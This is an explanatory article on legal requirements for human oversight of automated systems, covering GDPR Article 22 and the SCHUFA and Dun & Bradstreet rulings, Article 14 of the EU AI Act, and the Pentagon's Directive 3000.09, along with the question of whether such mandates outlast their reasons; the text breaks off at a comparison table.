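# Legal requirements for human oversight of AI, and how hard they are to repeal

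## What a human-oversight mandate is, and the argument that it may outlast its reasons

A human-oversight mandate is a binding legal or official rule that a person must decide, review, supervise or be able to stop what an automated system does. These rules cover credit scoring, hiring software, vehicles and weapons, among other things. The best known are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law; Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence; and Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, on autonomy in weapons. Legislators and officials wrote these rules partly because nobody could show that a machine's judgment deserved trust. It is harder to say whether the rules would be relaxed or repealed if somebody did show it.

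A German case illustrates what such a rule demands. A financial company let software decide on credit card applications. The software rejected some applicants with good credit scores, with no human input, according to *ETid 2892*, an entry in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of data-protection fines. The company answered with boilerplate, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined it €492,000. The fine is one of several penalties in an interim report of 30 September 2025, which Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) describes.

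The GDPR does not always require a lender to have someone read such an application before software refuses it. Article 22, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital to the GDPR (an explanatory passage that precedes the binding articles) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the EU's top court, the CJEU (2023), quoted that recital in its leading judgment on credit scores. But the right has exceptions, including one for decisions that are necessary for a contract. Where that exception applies, the applicant can still ask for a human to step in, put their own view and contest the outcome. The lender therefore has to have someone available after the decision, and it has to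 be able to explain what happened. According to datenschutz notizen, the Hamburg company was fined for failing to give that explanation.

The sums at stake can be tiny. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian dispute over a phone contract of €10 a month reached the same court. The operator had refused the contract after an automated credit check.

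### Four kinds of mandate

The definition leaves out voluntary promises and commercial terms. A mandate binds the user whoever the supplier is, whereas a buyer can avoid a seller's condition by going elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a dispute over one such condition. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to let the Defense Department use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

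Mandates differ in what they require. Article 22 gives the applicant a right to a human decision, which the lender must provide. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker, before anyone uses the product, to design it so that people can supervise it. This duty applies to high-risk systems, the categories that carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The US Senate Armed Services Committee drafted military rules of the same type in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets.

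A duty to staff a post is an older and blunter requirement that obliges an operator to put a qualified person in a particular seat, whether or not that person has much to do. Aviation authorities once required a third crew member in the cockpits of large airliners, and traffic codes have long assumed or required a driver in every vehicle.

The last kind of mandate requires senior approval, so people high up in an organisation make the judgment well before the system is used. Directive 3000.09 partly works this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), three top defense officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development starts. Three officials, including two of the original three, must approve it again before it is fielded.

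These duties would impose different burdens once a system had proved reliable. Senior approval requires some meetings and paperwork for each weapon. A staffed post costs a salary for as long as the machine runs, so pressure to remove the post would probably grow as the person in it had less to do. A right to a human decision may cost a company little until people start to invoke it.

### In the loop and on the loop

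Writers on autonomy also sort human roles by where the person fits in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Military writers add a third category, human out of the loop, for weapons that select and attack targets after activation without further operator intervention. The Pentagon calls these three kinds of system semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous.

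Whether an operator counts as in the loop or on the loop depends on a weapon's orders as well as its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to engage each target. The drone could move from in the loop to on the loop if its orders changed, with no new hardware. The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and it arguably met the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon. A mandate can therefore restrict what existing machines are able to do.

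Officials use these phrases loosely. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reads the directive differently, and its reading fits the text better. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

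A person can also be in the loop without affecting the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." In data protection law, the same problem arises with the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes a decision as solely automated when no relevant human step intervenes, so an irrelevant step could be disregarded. The CJEU's judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that computes credit scores and passes them to banks. The bank formally decided whether to grant the loan, but the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains that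 a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the court treated the score itself as the decision.

### Statutes, regulations and two sorts of directive

The legal form of a mandate determines who can change it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, it ordinarily needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. The nearest EU equivalent is a regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act. It applies directly in every member state once the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, have adopted it. An EU directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own law. The GDPR replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which already contained a rule on automated decisions.

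A US departmental directive is internal policy, an instruction from a department's leaders to its own staff, and not law. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum is also policy, and a clause at the end says it creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court.

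Congress requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of waivers as well. The Senate committee's draft would go further by writing the human-judgment requirement and the existing review process into statute. Much of the wording would stay the same, but undoing them would then take an act of Congress.

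### Repeal, and what falls short of it

Repealing a mandate removes it, while relaxing it narrows its scope, lowers its demands or allows exceptions. A formal repeal can be a relaxation in substance. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, repealed Article 22 but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. A mandate that is only policy can be repealed very quickly. A single sentence in Trump's memorandum rescinds and replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance.

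A waiver excuses one case without changing the rule. For example, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review of a weapon in cases of "urgent military need".

In July 2026, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A lender whose software refuses credit cards must therefore comply with Article 22 of the GDPR now, but with Article 14 of the AI Act only from the later date. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amended Act keeps its fundamental approach and that the changes are mainly to deadlines.

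Non-enforcement is the hardest of these to observe, because the law's text stays the same when nobody checks compliance. A funding cut to the office responsible for checking can be a warning sign. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as anticipated, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The cut is only proposed, and a smaller office might still do the work, but the requirement would have little effect if the office had too few people to do the testing.

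Anyone judging how durable these mandates are has to decide which of these events to count, because the rules will look almost permanent if only outright repeals count, but flimsy if every delay and waiver does too.

### The argument in five steps

The argument that mandates may outlast their reasons runs as follows.

1. Human-oversight mandates rest partly on a present inability to verify the judgment of AI systems.
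2. That inability may shrink.
3. Legal rules do not lapse when the reasons for them do.
4. The people able to change the rules often have reasons not to.
5. So a mandate may persist after the evidence has turned.

The argument depends on how far a mandate rests on the current limits of AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason of this kind when he explained the company's refusal to the Pentagon. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that "today" frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. That objection would no longer hold once somebody could show that the systems had become reliable enough. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat behind some of the provisions in the Senate draft, gave NOTUS a different kind of reason: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." If legislators keep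 a mandate for Gillibrand's reason, it has not outlasted its reasons, however well the machines perform, and the argument does not apply to it.

An AI system might judge well for years without anyone being able to demonstrate this to a regulator, and only the demonstration would undercut the mandate. Whether AI judgment becomes easier to verify therefore depends more on testing methods and track records than on raw capability. Governments are putting some effort into both. Trump's memorandum gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI, and the Senate draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Nobody yet knows whether any of this will suffice for a system that chooses targets or refuses loans, but the argument requires only that it might.

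The argument's third step is the most secure. Common-law judges have an old maxim that a rule ceases when its reason ceases, but they apply it to judge-made rules. A statute stays in force until the legislature changes it or it reaches an expiry date set in its own text, known as a sunset clause. Congress has written one for a related requirement. The Pentagon must report each year on its lethal autonomous weapons until 31 December 2029, when the duty ends regardless of what the reports contain.

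The claim about the people in charge is political, and it is the one most open to doubt. It is somewhat plausible, since an official who removes a safeguard can expect blame for the next accident and little thanks for a faster service. But the EU amended the AI Act about two years after adopting it, and the White House gave the Pentagon three months to revise a directive that had stood since 2023. The EU mostly changed dates, and the president's stated aim was faster adoption. Neither step rested on a finding that particular systems deserved more trust. The two cases show that mandates can be changed, but leave open whether evidence can lead to a change.

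### The opposite worry

Several members of Congress fear the reverse, that governments will drop human oversight before any such evidence exists. They have some grounds, since Trump's memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that he did not want the department to move so fast that it made policy without thinking about the consequences. He said that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. US forces already use AI models to help identify likely targets. That use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility.

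But the same memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He still wants Congress to write the central role of humans in decisions about force into law.

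Human oversight can also weaken while the rule requiring it remains in force. At the September hearing, Mysyshyn cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some military decisions from hours to minutes, and questioned whether a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated six months after its adoption. A rule that becomes outdated that quickly could end up too strict or too lax.

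Both worries can be justified, but for different rules. A departmental directive is more likely to be loosened too early, since a president can order it rewritten in 90 days. An EU regulation is more likely to outlast its reasons, since Parliament and Council must agree to amend it. If Congress moves the Pentagon's rule into statute, as the Senate committee proposes, that rule will be less likely to be loosened too early and more likely to outlast its reasons.

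## Article 22 of the GDPR: the right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 has the longest history of any rule on automated decisions. Its central sentence goes back to a French statute of 1978, by way of a 1995 EU directive. Legislators have rewritten it twice since 1978 and kept it both times. Judges have changed how much it covers through interpretation.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

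In its SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the CJEU held that the right in Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are all met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a welfare benefit. The other category is vaguer. The recital's examples are refused credit applications and online recruitment without human intervention. Trivial effects fall outside it. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a study of the 1995 rule, reports the European Commission's view that sending a commercial brochure to people selected by a computer would not count. Bygrave considers it plausible that charging a website visitor more because of a profile would count.

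If "solely" were read literally, the rule would cover nothing, because people write every program. Bygrave took the word to mean that no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome.

Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection regulators that advised on EU law before the GDPR took effect, wanted "necessary" read narrowly, according to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*.

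Paragraph 3 requires three safeguards (human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision) under both the consent and contract exceptions. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The CJEU has relied on the recital to hold that these include at least the same three, as well as sound statistical methods and steps to keep errors low.

Paragraph 4 restricts all three exceptions when a decision is based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. The organisation then needs either explicit consent to use the data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, it must also have suitable safeguards.

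None of the exceptions depends on how well the software performs, so a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by proving that its system makes fewer mistakes than its staff. The exception for authorising laws comes closest, since a national parliament could pass such a law after seeing good evidence, but it is not obliged to consider any.

### A prohibition, or a right to object

The word "right" in paragraph 1 led to a long dispute. If people have to invoke the right, a company may automate decisions until somebody objects, whereas if the paragraph is a prohibition, the company breaks the law from the first decision unless an exception applies. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, explains that the difference matters in practice because companies might be tempted to break a rule that depends on individual complaints, in the hope that nobody complains.

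The 1995 directive favoured the weaker reading. It told member states to grant a right, so a state could comply by letting people object, though Bygrave thought a state could also prohibit the decisions outright. The Working Party's guidelines, drafted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which worried some privacy lawyers. In IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, Eduardo Ustaran expected the main effects to be in education, finance, health and housing, and thought that charging different customers different prices "would effectively be prohibited".

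In SCHUFA the CJEU sided with the regulators and held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which a company can infringe even if no individual has invoked it.

### From a French bill to an EU regulation

The French rule came out of a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to bring together the state's records on each citizen under a single identifier. In 1974 *Le Monde* published an article about it headlined "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French", according to Vie publique, a French government information site. That November the president set up a commission and gave it six months to propose ways of developing computing that respected privacy and civil liberties, according to the *Rapport Tricot* (1975).

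The government's 1976 bill covered only courts and public administration. Parliament extended it to private decisions and made it stricter for judges. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), prohibits administrative and private decisions that assess human behaviour from being based solely on an automated profile. Court decisions of that kind may not be based on such a profile at all. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results.

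Djeffal found the reasons in a 1977 Senate report. The senators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States, but the machines they had in mind were mostly hypothetical. They feared that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that officials would avoid responsibility once a computer had given an answer. They also conceded that human decisions could be fallible.

The European Commission's first proposal for a directive, in 1990, followed the French wording closely. According to a later French government bill on the Assemblée nationale's site, France did much to inspire the directive. Djeffal reproduces the successive drafts. The main versions compare as follows.

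| Text | Decisions covered | Forbidden basis | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions that assess behaviour | Automated processing alone | None |
| French act, 1978 | The same, plus private decisions | An automated profile alone; for courts, any use of one as a basis | None |
| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions that assess conduct | An automated profile alone | None |
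| Directive 95/46/EC, Article 15 | Decisions with legal or significant effects | Automated evaluation of personal aspects alone | Contract; authorising law |
| European Parliament's draft, 2014 | Profiling with legal or significant effects | Automated processing, "solely or predominantly" | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 (2016) | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Automated processing alone | Contract; authorising law; explicit consent |

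The Commission gave two reasons for the directive's rule, both of which Bygrave quotes. In 1990 it wanted people to be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and objected to institutions judging someone solely by a "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The Commission said this might become a serious problem. Researchers now call it automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Governments disagreed about whether the directive should contain such a rule, and the version they agreed on had exceptions that the French act lacked.

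The GDPR changed the rule again, so that it no longer applies only to the evaluation of "personal aspects". As worded, it covers any solely automated decision that has the required effects. The Commission had rejected consent as an exception in the early 1990s but proposed it in 2012. The right to human intervention first appeared in the 2012 proposal as an example of a safeguard, and became a minimum requirement in the final text. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter comparing the two versions, concludes that Article 22 gives stronger protection on its face, but expresses doubts about it.

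The 2012 proposal would also have let the Commission specify the safeguards further through delegated acts, which can change or supplement parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. That would have made the rule easier to adjust, but the final text does not include this power.

By 2016 the reasons had changed too. The recital mentions inaccurate data, errors and discrimination. According to Djeffal, the Commission also wanted to avoid hampering useful services, or putting people off existing ones through fear of constant monitoring. Of all the reasons recorded since 1977, better software could most directly address the worries about errors and discrimination. The others concern responsibility, participation and a humane process. A more accurate machine might even worsen the worry about abdicated responsibility, since its users would have less reason to question it. Celeste and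 De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, observe that EU law restricts automated systems even though they can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than people.

So the survival of the rule since 1978 is weak evidence that mandates outlast their reasons, because legislators kept finding new reasons and most of the old ones never depended on machines being bad at the job. It is better evidence that the wording tends to persist. In April 2018, as France adapted its law to the GDPR, a committee of the National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which repeats the 1978 ban on court decisions based on automated profiling in nearly the same words. The rule has also spread. Djeffal reproduces a Moroccan provision close to the French one, and the Council of Europe has put a similar right into its data protection convention.

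### SCHUFA: the score becomes the decision

The woman, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

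The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision, provided that the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to include the result of a calculation. They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, applicants could not get the explanation they have a right to. The agency would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because banks generally do not know how the agency arrives at its scores.

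SCHUFA did not lose outright, because the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring authorised what the company did. The court had already expressed serious doubts.

Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that credit agencies, and not just lenders, must now comply with Article 22. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a parallel on the day of the judgment with AI systems, which also often do preparatory work. A firm that ranks job applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position if the employers rely heavily on its rankings.

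In 2014 the European Parliament tried to extend the rule to decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, but failed to get that word into the final text. The judgment achieves part of the same result without changing the meaning of "solely". The judges applied the word to the score, which is computed without human involvement, instead of to the loan decision. Their reasoning relies on there being three parties, so it is less clear what follows when a bank computes the score itself.

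### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a right to an explanation

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what a person can find out about an automated decision. CK was the customer who could not get the €10-a-month phone contract. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company pleaded trade secrecy and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing further since the ruling.

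The company had indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

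The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's case by case. Austria could not keep a law that generally excluded access to trade secrets.

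Article 22 does not mention explanations. Only the recital does, and scholars had argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. The court found this right in Article 15, which covers access to one's data, and justified it largely by Article 22, reasoning that people cannot usefully contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. This was the second time in 15 months that the court had made the rule stricter without any change to its text.

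### One score, one clerk

Suppose an agency gives a loan applicant a low score and sends it to a bank. A clerk at the bank has the power to approve the loan but refuses it, as the clerk does nearly every time a score is that low. Before SCHUFA, Article 22 might not have applied to either the agency or the bank, because the agency could have argued that it only supplied information, and the bank could have argued that a person made the decision.

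Now the score counts as a decision, because the bank draws strongly on it. The agency computed it without human involvement, and it significantly affects the applicant, because a low score almost always leads to a refusal. The agency therefore needs an exception. It could rely on the applicant's prospective contract with the bank, but would have to show that an automated score was necessary for that contract. It could also seek the applicant's explicit consent, or rely on a national law that authorises scoring and contains proper safeguards. If it used health data, it would also have to satisfy paragraph 4.

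If the applicant consented, the agency must have someone who can review the score, listen to the applicant and deal with a challenge. It must also explain the score, perhaps by saying that two fewer missed payments would have raised it by a stated amount. The applicant may still not get the loan. Bygrave concluded that, under the 1995 version, a successful objection obliged the decision-maker to review its criteria critically, but not to change them.

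The clerk matters most to the bank's own position, because the bank has also made a solely automated decision if the clerk's involvement is not meaningful. Under the Working Party's guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies automated profiles without any influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that a reviewer who steps in at the person's request should assess all the relevant data, including any new information the person provides.

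The clerk in the example has the authority but may lack the competence, since a clerk who does not know how the agency produced the score has little basis for judging when it is wrong. To satisfy the guidelines, the clerk would at least have to read the rest of the file, consider facts that the score may have missed, such as a new job, and sometimes reach a different answer because of them. In 2014, France's Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law, recommended that the intervention be real and not merely formal, according to a parliamentary question on the Assemblée nationale's site. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, asked the regulators to draw a firmer line between a person who decides on a loan from an automated profile and an algorithm that decides by itself. Djeffal notes that some scholars take the opposite view and stress that the person who formally decides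 is accountable even if they contributed little.

Neither CJEU judgment settles what a clerk must do. In SCHUFA the judges inferred the importance of the score from how often banks followed it, and did not examine how any clerk worked. But a conscientious clerk who reads every file will still agree with a very accurate score nearly every time, and from outside the bank this looks the same as rubber-stamping. If agreement rates remain the main evidence, the more accurate a scoring system becomes, the more likely its scores are to count as solely automated decisions. A record of what the clerk looked at and why the clerk agreed or disagreed would be better evidence, but it takes more work to collect.

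### Enforcement

Enforcement actions under Article 22 seem to be uncommon, though apparently no one has published a count. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the CJEU had its first opportunity to interpret the article in SCHUFA, in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Even the Hamburg fine was for failing to explain refusals, not for automating them.

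The people who do invoke these rights wait a long time. OQ's complaint took more than five years to reach a ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then went back to Germany. CK won in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to get her explanation in 2025.

There may be few cases for reasons other than companies ignoring the rule. In 2000 Bygrave thought that fully automated decisions of the kind it covers were still far from widespread, and for years a company could hope to stay outside the rule by having a clerk sign off. Rejected applicants may also never learn that software made the decision. Most companies have little reason to campaign against a rule that costs them little, which may be part of why it has lasted. The SCHUFA ruling raised that cost for credit agencies and for anyone else who sells scores.

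## Article 14 of the AI Act: oversight built into high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act applies when a company designs the software, earlier than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to a decision about a person. Article 14 also covers systems that make no decisions about individuals, such as a safety component in a medical device. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, but no company has had to comply with Article 14 yet, because a postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the article would first have applied.

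### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Under the classification rules in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use its provider intends. (A provider develops a system and places it on the market, while a deployer uses it.)

Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

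A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt, and must document the assessment and register the system.

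Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, which is judged by the provider's marketing as well as its code. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose system presented as suitable for almost anything as high-risk, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published the draft in May 2026, over three months after the Act's deadline for the final version.

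Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The type of involvement may, however, help to show that the system does only narrow or preparatory work. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that oversight is a duty that follows from the high-risk label and does not affect whether the label applies.

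### What the overseer must be able to do

Paragraph 1, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, including through suitable interfaces. The article does not define "effectively".

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Those requirements cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, so oversight is partly a backstop for risks that better engineering doesn't remove. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and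 lack of transparency. Most of these are technical faults that could diminish. The argument that mandates may outlast their reasons therefore fits Article 14 better than Article 22, which legislators also justified by the value of taking part in decisions about oneself. It still doesn't fit perfectly, because even an accurate system can infringe fundamental rights.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A system with lower risks could need lighter oversight without any change in the law. But greater autonomy could require stricter oversight, and companies may well give their systems more autonomy as they come to trust them. Paragraph 1 still requires that people be able to oversee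 any system in the high-risk category, however low its risks.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a school uses software to mark exams. The teacher in charge must be able to:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, such as a whole class failing one question;
- remain aware of automation bias;
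- interpret the marks correctly, with whatever tools are available for this;
- decide not to use the software, or disregard or reverse a mark;
- intervene while the software is running, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Awareness of automation bias is an odd thing to include in a design requirement, because a provider can warn users about the bias on screen or in the manual but cannot ensure that a tired teacher will question the system's output.

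Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate there. A false match could do the most harm in these areas. To use the exception, a government only has to provide in law that two checks would be disproportionate, and does not have to show that the software is accurate.

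### No approval of each output

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to reverse a result or stop the system, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output before the system acts. A human on the loop can therefore be enough, and an overseer does not breach the article merely by agreeing with every output.

Legislators wrote stricter requirements into the Act where they wanted them. The two-person check puts people in the loop, since nobody may act on a match until two people have confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 26*, on the duties of deployers, also bars police who run biometric identification on recorded material from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the software's output. This rule has no exception like the one in paragraph 5 of Article 14.

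Proportionality may still lead to case-by-case approval in some settings. If a system's errors do serious harm before anyone can reverse them, a stop button does little good, and oversight might be effective only if the system waits for a person's approval. Article 14 leaves that judgment to the provider in the first instance.

### The provider designs, the deployer staffs

Article 26 requires the deployer, not the provider, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Otherwise it is free to organise its staff as it likes.

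Many deployers seem unready for this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has had any training or is allowed to overrule the software.

A deployer can become a provider. If an employer turns a general-purpose chatbot that is not classed as high-risk into a tool for screening job applicants, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including those under Article 14. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must supply technical documentation and other help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

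Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. The 2026 amendments extended this lower cap to somewhat larger firms. Using a practice that the Act bans outright carries a higher maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

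### One hiring tool under two laws

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill 200 posts. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment. The seller can't rely on the exception for preparatory work because the tool profiles applicants.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits the chain from letting the tool reject the 8,000 lowest-scoring applicants without anyone looking at them, unless an exception applies. If the chain relies on consent or on necessity for a contract, it must also give rejected applicants a human review on request. Article 14 requires a tool that a trained recruiter can monitor, override and stop, but it does not prohibit the automatic rejections. The recruiter might read a sample of the rejected applications each day and stop the tool if good candidates kept appearing in it.

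If a recruiter instead reads every application and makes the actual decision, the decisions are no longer solely automated. The seller might still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, as SCHUFA did, if the recruiter draws strongly on the score. Article 14 still applies, because human involvement does not change the tool's purpose.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
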